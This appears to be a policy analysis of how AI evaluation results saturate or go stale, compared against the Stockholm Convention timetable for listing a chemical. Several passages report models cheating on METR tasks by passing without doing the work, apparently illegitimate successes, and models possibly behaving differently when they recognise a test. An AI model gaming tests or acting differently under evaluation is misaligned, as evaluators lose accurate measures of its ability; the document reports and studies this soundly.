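The same February audit found many faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had built to remove faulty problems from an older benchmark. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. For the audit, it took the 138 that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these.

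In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the automatic tests were too strict. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a working solution that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the problem description. For example, one problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

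That makes 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the record at the time was 80.9%. The best score had risen only six points in six months. The faulty questions probably caused some of that slowdown, but someone who saw only the scores would have attributed it to the models.

Leaked answers can also help a model pass faulty questions. A model trained on the original fix can reproduce a function name that the question never mentions, and so pass a test that rejects other correct solutions. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems that had appeared in their training data. Near the top of the scale, where faulty problems made up a large share of those still unsolved, a higher score could simply mean that a model had memorized more answers.

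OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, also moved its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the group said it expected the benchmark to give a clearer signal and help ground discussions of AI safety. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, less than five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken.

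OpenAI's automatic filter flagged 286 problems. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated these and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged problem and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. An independent auditor had checked the whole benchmark and found 15% to 24% of it unsolvable (*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*). The auditor had reported the faults to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

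The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems were broken, a model that solved every sound problem and no broken ones would score about 70%. So the leading model must have passed some broken ones. It could have remembered the original code, guessed what the tests required or benefited from tests that were too lenient. The engineers thought that 9.4% of the benchmark had lenient tests, which accept incomplete fixes. The February audit of SWE-bench Verified could not have found many such tests, because it looked only at problems that a model had trouble with.

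In May 2026 an AI-assisted review also flagged fatal errors in about a third of the expert-written mathematics problems in FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch published a corrected version in June, having fixed or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%). The problems had been mostly private since they were written, which protected the answers but also meant that few outsiders could find the mistakes.

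ARC Prize guarded better against faulty questions by having people try them first. Between two and ten ordinary people attempted each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, and at least two solved it, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). This works for puzzles that anyone can do in a few minutes, but it would be much harder for problems that take a specialist several days.

### Which old scores still count

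A saturated test still proves a minimum level of ability. Astra's 40 out of 41 shows that it can solve problems like those in Tier 4, and that will stay true when later models are released. Testers can no longer use the test to find out how much more Astra can do or whether its successor is better. But a minimum could be enough for a treaty that listed a capability as soon as any model reached a stated level.

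The minimum covers only the kind of task in the test. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said a near-perfect score would not prove general human-level intelligence because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and it repeated the point after Astra's result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues more broadly that benchmarks leave out much of the mess of real work because they need tasks a machine can mark right or wrong. He also says that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much weaker performance than the benchmarks suggest. These limits are a good reason to describe a listed capability narrowly, but they do not undo the finding that a model can do the tasks it did.

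A defective test is a bigger problem for a committee because the error can be in either direction. Overly strict tests understate ability, while leaked answers and lenient tests overstate it. A committee that had accepted a score of 80% on SWE-Bench Pro could not correct it by adding a margin of error, and someone would have to score the models again.

In January 2026, Epoch corrected two faulty Tier 4 problems. One had a fault in its grading program, so Epoch re-marked the models' old answers and found that five model versions had been right. The other had a fault in the question itself, so re-marking wasn't enough and Epoch had to run the problem again on every model that had scored above 10%. This kind of correction is possible only while the old models are still available.

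Comparisons between models hold up better than their scores. The June correction raised FrontierMath scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Epoch's posts as collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A dossier's claim that one model was better than another at mathematics would probably have remained correct, but any figure for the share of problems a model could solve would have needed updating.

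More of these corrections are likely. OpenAI says flaws are easier to detect than they were a short time ago, because investigators can use better models to check the questions. A benchmark could therefore look sound when a committee adopts its report and turn out to be faulty before the conference votes.

### The ceiling on METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete, which has no obvious maximum, unlike a percentage score. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

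The measure still has a ceiling, set by the longest tasks in the suite. Of the 228 tasks METR was using in the spring of 2026, only five would take a person 16 hours or longer. When a model completes most of the shorter tasks, the task length at which it succeeds half the time falls within or beyond the range of those five, and each of them makes up a fifth of the evidence at that length. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

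In June METR published results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks by passing them without doing the work as intended. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, and a committee could not have chosen between them without first deciding what cheating shows about a model's ability.

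METR updated its time-horizon measure on 20 November 2026. That day, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The lengths of the longer tasks are estimates, because timing a person on a task that takes weeks means paying a specialist for weeks, and one attempt would not be enough.

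Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks in the new suite that take a person about a working week. That is about 40 hours, which is lower than two of the three figures for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't show that Astra is worse, because the tasks are different and the higher figures for Sol came from beyond the range where the old suite worked.

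The open-ended tasks are far from saturated. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tests like these may last longer, but their results are harder for outsiders to repeat, because staff have to judge the work and other judges might mark it differently.

### Tests written for dangerous capabilities

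The cyber tests in OpenAI's September announcement have worn out in much the same way. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Astra, without its usual safeguards, scored 100%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have learned about these old flaws in training, so it built a new version from flaws from June to August 2026. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%.

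Leaks may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Still, Astra looked about a quarter better than Sol on the old version and seven times better on the new one. A company's safety staff would draw very different conclusions from those two results. The new version will wear out too, once companies train models on text that discusses the summer's flaws.

In OpenAI's other new test, SRE-Bench, a model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four attempts, so the test can measure almost no further improvement. On ExploitGym, a harder test of attacks on known flaws, Astra scored only 42.4%.

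These results show that dangerous-capability tests can saturate, but not how long they usually last. Estimating that requires each test's release date, the best score at release and the date the test stopped being useful, and few such figures are published. Developers have good reason to keep many of these tests private, since publishing the questions would leak the answers and might help an attacker.

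Record-keeping is poor even for ordinary benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. Its system can record that a benchmark is out of date or has a newer version, but only if the benchmark's developer volunteers the information. Only one organisation had published results for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark. Where more than one had, the results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

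There is little research on the question either. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating AI agents, and only 14 dealt mainly with whether a system's behaviour stays acceptable over time. Until someone collects the dates for dangerous-capability tests, the general benchmarks are the nearest guide. Tier 4 and the two ARC-AGI sets took five to 17 months to saturate, and OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified after 18 months.

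Laboratory trials with untrained volunteers may stay useful for longer, because there is no list of answers for the AI system to have memorised and the volunteers' practical skill limits the result as much as the model does. They are also slow and expensive, so a committee would have fewer of them.

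## How AI results go out of date while the test still works

A test can have sound questions and private answers and still produce results that soon stop describing the AI systems in use. The company may replace the model. Other testers may get better performance from it, or the first testers may have had too little time. An ability that only one company's customers could use may become available to anyone with enough computing power. All four problems affect a laboratory trial from 2025, even though its design was much stronger than that of most AI tests.

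### A laboratory trial of AI help for novices

AI models do well on written questions about biology, but someone who wants to make a virus also has to do the lab work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with that work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour lesson in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone.

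The participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Their five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. They had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce the virus and measure RNA. The researchers told them the goals but gave them no instructions or other guidance, and the list of available materials included some that the tasks didn't require. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

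The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was success in all three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded in all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The difference could easily be due to chance, but so few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a large effect. Its results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a separate group of experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

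Some results suggested a smaller benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days earlier. Across the last four tasks, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it is weaker evidence than a registered result.

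For the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The paper is dated 18 February 2026, six months after the last session. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last twelve sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five, and newer models had overtaken both by the time the paper came out. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February 2026, scores 155.9. GPT-5's lead over o3, an OpenAI model available from the trial's first day, is about half as large.

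The trial still shows what the models of mid-2025 did for beginners, but it is harder to say what newer models would do. They may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, but a beginner who has never handled living cells may learn more from a video than from a better written answer. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, because biology-specific AI tools are improving and people are getting better at using AI.

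### Retired models and what replication then means

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks at the top. It treats any increase, however small, as a change of leader, and says that some leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

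A model that has lost the lead can still be tested until its company retires it, which companies say they do to free computing capacity for newer models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months for most models but allows as little as two weeks for previews. The table shows when the main models in the biology trial left or were due to leave the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model.

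| Model used in the trial | Released | Left the API, or due to leave | Months available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 23 October 2026 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 |

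The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a service that collects software announcements. Google said on 18 September that it would keep serving the Gemini 2.5 models until further notice, then announced the change on 2 November.

Some of the models left the companies' consumer products earlier. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February, five days before the date on the trial's paper. According to The Decoder, GPT-4.5 was to follow in June and o3 in August. A researcher who read the paper in February would have had about four months to repeat the trial before the first of its models left the API. The original trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, after the researchers had recruited and trained the participants.

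Replication usually means repeating a test under the same conditions to see whether the result holds. After a model is retired, outsiders can still re-mark its saved answers, as Epoch did for one FrontierMath problem, but they cannot find out what the model would have done with a better prompt. They can also run the test on a newer model, but if the result differs, they cannot tell whether the first testers made a mistake or the newer model is different. A treaty committee may care more about the newer model, but it would then be relying on an old result that nobody can check.

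Repeating an old test on a new model can be difficult. Testers often lower the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, so that repeated runs give similar results. Anthropic's newer models reject any temperature other than the default, and Google deprecated the setting in July 2026. OpenAI also planned to close its Evals platform, which developers used to run tests, on 30 November 2026, so anyone with tests there had to move them.

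Companies also differ in how they handle requests for a retired model. Anthropic returns an error, so the tester knows the model is gone. Google can pass the request to a newer model. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and replaced it eight weeks later, and requests for 3.7 now go to 3.8. A tester who reran an old script and missed the announcement could record 3.8's results as 3.7's.

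The names people see in chat products are even less reliable. The Decoder reports that OpenAI changed how GPT-5.5 Instant writes its answers without changing the name. In *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, a user complained on OpenAI's developer forum that a ChatGPT option had moved to a new model without warning. The reply explained that three of the reasoning options now ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

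Researchers often don't say exactly which version of a model they tested. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, checked 40 studies published in the year to July 2026. Only seven gave a dated version of the model or something equally exact. In 35 of the 40, at least one of the models had a successor by the time the study appeared, and only three studies had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor. The median age of the newest model in each study was 281 days overall, 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints, which researchers post before peer review.

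Iacono chose the studies by hand, coded them alone and had help from an AI model, so the figures may not hold for the whole field. They do show that fast publication does not guarantee recent evidence. Three of the preprints, all posted on the same day in July 2026, tested no model less than about 15 months old. The biology trial's newest model was 195 days old by the same measure, which is old for a preprint in Iacono's sample but recent compared with the journal articles.

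A retired model may become available again. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) and hopes to make old models public again. OpenAI may sell some customers continued access after the shutdown date. Amazon and Google, which also offer Claude models on their cloud services, set some retirement dates of their own. Access that ends for other reasons can also return. Iacono reports that Anthropic's Fable 5, one of the models withdrawn in June 2026 after the letter from the US Commerce Department, was available again on 1 July.

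These arrangements depend on the companies. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says one downside of retiring models is that it limits research. A treaty could require companies to keep every version that a dossier relies on and let independent testers use it. This seems feasible, since keeping a copy is much easier than serving it to millions of users.

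### Newer versions and better elicitation

A score can also go out of date while the tested model is still available. If better prompts or tools raise the score of an unchanged model, the lower score understated the model's ability from the start. For example, different test software raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%. The company may also release a newer version that scores higher, but that doesn't make the first result wrong about the old version.

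Newer versions of a model can arrive within weeks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and in May a newer version completed it in six of ten. With so few attempts, chance could explain much of the difference, but both results show that a model could carry out the whole attack. In June Anthropic marked Mythos Preview as deprecated, the step before retirement, without setting a removal date.

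Scores can also change a lot between numbered versions. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July. Iacono collected the company's comparisons of the two, which show gains of 5.8 to 15.1 points on four tests. The largest gain was on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. These are the developer's own figures, and changes in prompts and software may account for part of the gains.

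In the biology trial, the participants themselves elicited the models' capabilities. Over the eight weeks, some used almost no AI and others used 1.4 million tokens. Four in ten never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could analyse images. In the cell task, neither the amount of AI use nor the number of images uploaded predicted success.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why the models helped less than their benchmark scores suggested. Benchmarks may overstate how useful a model is to beginners, who cannot always tell a wrong answer from a right one or think of the next question to ask. Or these beginners may have needed more practice than a four-hour lesson gave them. The trial cannot separate the two explanations. If the second is right, the result would go out of date sooner, because a later group of beginners who had learned to use AI better in everyday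 life could get more help from the same models.

### Less than a week to test

Outside testers often have so little time with a model that their results may understate its ability from the start. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reviewed published reports and found that outside testers usually get days, not weeks (*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in September 2025.

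A week is enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to write new ones for a model's particular strengths, find out why an attempt failed, or repeat runs to reduce the effect of chance. If a model fails because its tools were set up badly, testers who run out of time may report that it lacks the ability. They may also overstate a danger if they have no time to rerun a surprising success. A trial like the one in Boston could not fit into a week.

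Most testers can only send the model questions and read its answers, which Charnock and colleagues call black-box access. With grey-box access they would also see some of the model's internal data, such as the probability it assigned to each word. With white-box access they could examine everything inside the model and retrain it. Black-box testers can still learn a lot if the company turns off the safety filters and shows them the model's written reasoning, which helps them tell a refusal from a failure. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and their answers alone may not reveal this.

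Testing the public version gives people more time, but the filters apply again. Limits on requests per user may also prevent testers from making enough attempts. According to Iacono, requests that set off the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 could go to an older model, Opus 4.8. An outsider who asked Fable 5 about dangerous topics might therefore have measured Opus 4.8, which has a lower score on Epoch's index.

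Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give outside testers "appropriate" access, but the code does not specify how long access should last or what it should include. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. The lowest is black-box access with little information about the model, for minor updates or models that pose little risk. The middle is grey-box access with substantial information, for models clearly more capable than the last. The highest is white-box access with full information, for the largest advances or when the decision to release depends on the results.

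Companies have reasons to keep testers' access short. Staff have to support the testers, a long evaluation can delay a release, and testers with deep access could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think these problems are manageable because auditors in other industries handle secrets under confidentiality agreements and on supervised premises. That is plausible for leaks, but these measures don't prevent delays, which matter most to companies that release a new model every few months.

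They do not measure how far a short test understates a model's ability, so a committee could not correct an old result by adding a standard margin. It could ask for a second evaluation a few months after release, with more time and the filters off. This would have been possible for Sonnet 4.5 until Anthropic retired it on 30 November 2026, 14 months after release.

### Open-weight models catch up

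An evaluation of a closed model, which runs only on a company's computers, usually supports a judgement about risk as well as ability. The company can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and nobody can recall the copies. Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, the evaluation may still be right about what the closed model can do, but the judgement about who can use that ability is out of date.

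Epoch's index gives a rough idea of how long open-weight models take to catch up. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scored 150.0. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out eight and a half months later, in April 2026, and scored 151.4. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.5, passed o3 in January 2026, about nine months after OpenAI released o3. The lag differs between models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4 in November 2025, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released seven months later, scored slightly lower.

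The index has wide margins of error. Its 95% range is 148.6 to 158.0 for Kimi K2.6 and 147.3 to 156.3 for GPT-5, so the true lag could be months longer or shorter. The index also measures general ability, so two models with the same score may differ in hacking or biology. A committee would have to test the open-weight models directly to learn whether a listed capability had spread. It would have time to do so, because downloaded copies of the models remain usable.

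The biology trial has the same problem. Its participants used closed models without safety classifiers, which members of the public could not do. By April 2026 anyone with enough computing power could run a model with about the same index score as the best one in the trial, without any company's classifiers blocking requests.

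## An AI capability put through the Stockholm timetable

Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (MCCPs) went through the Stockholm procedure between January 2022 and December 2026. Over the same years, AI models went from finishing sentences to doing hours of software work on their own. Comparing the best models available at each stage of the chemical's review shows roughly what a committee reviewing an AI capability would have known at each decision. The comparison uses METR's 50% time horizon because METR has estimates for models going back to 2019.

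### Replaying 2022 to 2026

| Stage of the MCCP file | Date | Best AI models with an estimate | 50% time horizon | Growth since screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | January 2022 | GPT-3 | 9 seconds | – |
| Risk profile adopted | September 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 4 times |
| Risk management evaluation adopted | October 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 23 times |
| Recommendation | September 2024 | first reasoning models | about 15 to 30 minutes | 100 to 200 times |
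| Vote to list | May 2025 | o3 | 121 minutes | about 800 times |
| UN sends out the text | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | about 2,400 times |
| Controls bind most parties | December 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | at least 6,400 times |

The horizons for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are METR's older estimates, taken from Wikipedia. Those for GPT-4 and o3 come from METR (2026), and those for late 2024 and GPT-5.2 come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data. The last row is a minimum because of the ceiling on METR's older tasks. GPT-6 Astra has since finished week-long tasks in the newer set.

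The UN notified governments of the listing on 16 December 2025, according to Enviliance's *Singapore Issues Document Announcing Start Dates for MCCP and LC PFCA Regulations* (2026), so their one-year period to object ends on 16 December 2026. The best horizon nearly tripled in the seven months between the vote and the notification.

Suppose a government had proposed in 2021 that the parties list the ability to complete, without human help, software work that takes a skilled person a full day. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how long different tasks take people. Picking the one program file out of four file names takes three seconds, and finding a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty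 times faster takes eight hours.

GPT-3 had a horizon of nine seconds, so it could usually have picked out the file but not found the fact. The proposer would have had a forecast but no evidence that any system had the ability, so the committee would probably have set the proposal aside.

A committee that accepted forecasts would have had other problems. The Stockholm committee asked for evidence on MCCPs between 1 February and 14 March 2022, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Annex E CP Submission*. GPT-3.5 came out that March with a horizon four times as long as GPT-3's, so most of the evidence in an AI file would have been about an outdated model. The committee adopted the risk profile in September, two months before ChatGPT's release. In October 2023 it finished assessing who used MCCPs and what a ban would cost. It could not have done this for AI that does a day's software work,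 because no such system existed.

The committee would also have made all its decisions before the measure in the table existed. Kwa and colleagues introduced time horizons in March 2025, six months after the committee recommended listing MCCPs and two months before the vote. New methods also appeared during the MCCP review. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) records that Andreas Buser of Switzerland pointed to ways of analysing chlorinated paraffins that did not exist when MCCPs were proposed for listing. Laboratories can use those methods on the same molecules, but METR could not test GPT-3 itself because OpenAI had withdrawn it. METR instead tested a later model that OpenAI described as equivalent.

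Some models would never have reached the file. METR does not have the staff to measure every release, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has no estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Companies also have models that outsiders have not seen. According to Metavert, METR estimated time horizons of about 12 hours for the best public models of early 2026 and thought that companies' internal models were probably at 16 hours or more.

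Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is the first model in Metavert's table with a horizon above eight hours. Its estimate is 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61, so the true crossing of the eight-hour mark may have come slightly later. The release came nine months after the vote and ten months before the controls would bind anyone.

A committee that acted on a forecast in 2022 would still have produced controls about ten months too late. A committee that waited for a system able to do the work could have screened the proposal in September 2026 at the earliest, and its controls would bind most parties towards the end of 2030, nearly five years after the ability appeared. Chemicals committees rarely have to choose between acting on a forecast and waiting, because the substance usually exists before anyone proposes to list it.

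### Filing a proposal in December 2026

A government that files a proposal in December 2026 has just missed the committee's yearly meeting. The committee would screen the capability in autumn 2027, adopt a risk profile in autumn 2028 and recommend a listing in autumn 2029. The conference would already have met that spring and would not vote until spring 2031, and the controls would bind most parties in late 2032. A proposal filed in time for the September 2026 meeting could have reached the 2029 conference, two years earlier.

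If a measure doubles at a steady rate, its growth during a delay is:

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If a measure doubles every 4 months, a 12-month delay contains three doublings, so the measure grows by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The table uses doubling times of 4 months, close to METR's estimate for recent years, and 7 months, close to its estimate for the whole period since 2019.

| Delay | Where the Stockholm procedure has a delay of this length | Growth if the measure doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
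|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | notice before a vote | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | gap between two committee meetings | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 48 months | shortest path from screening to a binding rule | 4,096 times | 116 times |

A vote in April 2031 would come 52 months after December 2026. By then the horizon would have grown by a factor of about 8,200 at the faster rate and about 170 at the slower one. A horizon of one working week would become roughly 160 years of work at the faster rate, or three and a half years at the slower one.

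A time horizon of 160 years is not a sound basis for planning, because METR counts only tasks that people cannot split into independent pieces, and hardly any such task would take one person that long. The measure would lose most of its meaning well before it reached that length.

The same formula, solved for the delay, gives the longest wait that keeps growth within a tolerated limit:

longest delay = doubling time × log₂(tolerated growth)

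Here log₂ is the number of doublings that make up the growth, so log₂ of 8 is 3.

| Tolerated growth | Longest delay if the measure doubles every 4 months | Longest delay if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.3 months | 4.1 months |
| 2 times | 4 months | 7 months |
| 4 times | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10 times | 13 months | 23 months |

Even if parties tolerated tenfold growth, they would have less than two years to act, and the committee's three meetings alone span two years. A 48-month procedure would keep growth to tenfold only if the doubling time were more than 14 months.

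METR's margins of error are one guide to how much growth to tolerate. In January 2026, it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. The true figure could therefore have been more than twice the estimate when METR published it, and a committee that relied on the result would already be accepting a possible error of that size. Growth during a delay adds to that error. If an estimate is half the true figure at publication, after one doubling time it will be a quarter of what the best models can do.

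### How far the estimated rates move

The replay is a rough check on the formula. In the 32 months from the risk profile in September 2022 to the vote in May 2025, the best horizon grew from 36 seconds to 121 minutes, or about 200-fold. The formula gives 256-fold growth with a doubling time of four months and 24-fold growth with seven. Seven months was METR's headline estimate at the time of the vote, so a delegate who used it would have underestimated the growth by a factor of about eight.

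Researchers have since revised their estimates several times. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures horizons for hacking tasks, at a success rate of 80%, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Date of estimate | Source | Tasks and period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Kwa and colleagues | software, since 2019 | 207 days (6.8 months) |
| November 2025 | AISI | hacking | 8 months |
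| January 2026 | METR, old set of tasks | software, since 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) |
| January 2026 | METR, new set of tasks | software, since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026 | METR, new set of tasks | software, since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| February 2026 | AISI | hacking, since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| October 2026 | Metavert, from METR's data | software, since 2023 | 129 days (4.2 months) |

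In three months, AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7. Over a 48-month procedure, the older rate gives 64-fold growth and the newer one almost 1,200-fold. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time, but this check could not account for later models. By May, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had beaten both trends by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. It calls its curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

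METR's estimates changed in January mostly because it changed its tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the one for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues found an even larger effect when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark OpenAI later abandoned. The doubling time there was about 70 days, compared with 143 on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

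Forecasts several years ahead can fail much sooner than expected. *Think Fast* measured how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its median forecast was that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, with 30 minutes expected by the end of the decade. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, gave a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. The estimate is loose because Astra was close to the top of their scale, but even the bottom of its wider range, 8 minutes, was above the forecast for 2028.

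Growth could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January update, expects a slower pace from 2026 or 2027, once companies spend a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and can no longer raise that share as quickly. Kwa and colleagues thought limits on computing power could slow the trend, while AI systems doing AI research could speed it up. They expected real forecasts to have larger errors than their own extrapolation.

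### Longer tasks and greater danger

Doubling a model's time horizon does not make it twice as dangerous. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can mark most of them, whereas real attackers face people who notice them and respond. The simulated company networks that AISI uses have no defenders, and the attacker starts inside. Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) discusses, so a long horizon for software is weak evidence of ability in laboratory work.

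The danger a model poses can change very little over several doublings of its time horizon and then rise sharply. If an attack takes a skilled person ten hours, a model whose horizon grows from one minute to one hour has doubled it almost six times and still can't carry out the attack. Two doublings from five hours, to twenty, would probably make the attack possible. AISI saw a similar jump when it tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" that no model had completed before, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

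Time horizons also depend on the reliability required. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizons are 6.4 hours and 90 minutes, although the margins of error overlap. An attacker who can keep trying would prefer Opus, but one with a single chance might do better with Gemini. The longest horizons are probably somewhat too high because, according to Metavert, METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

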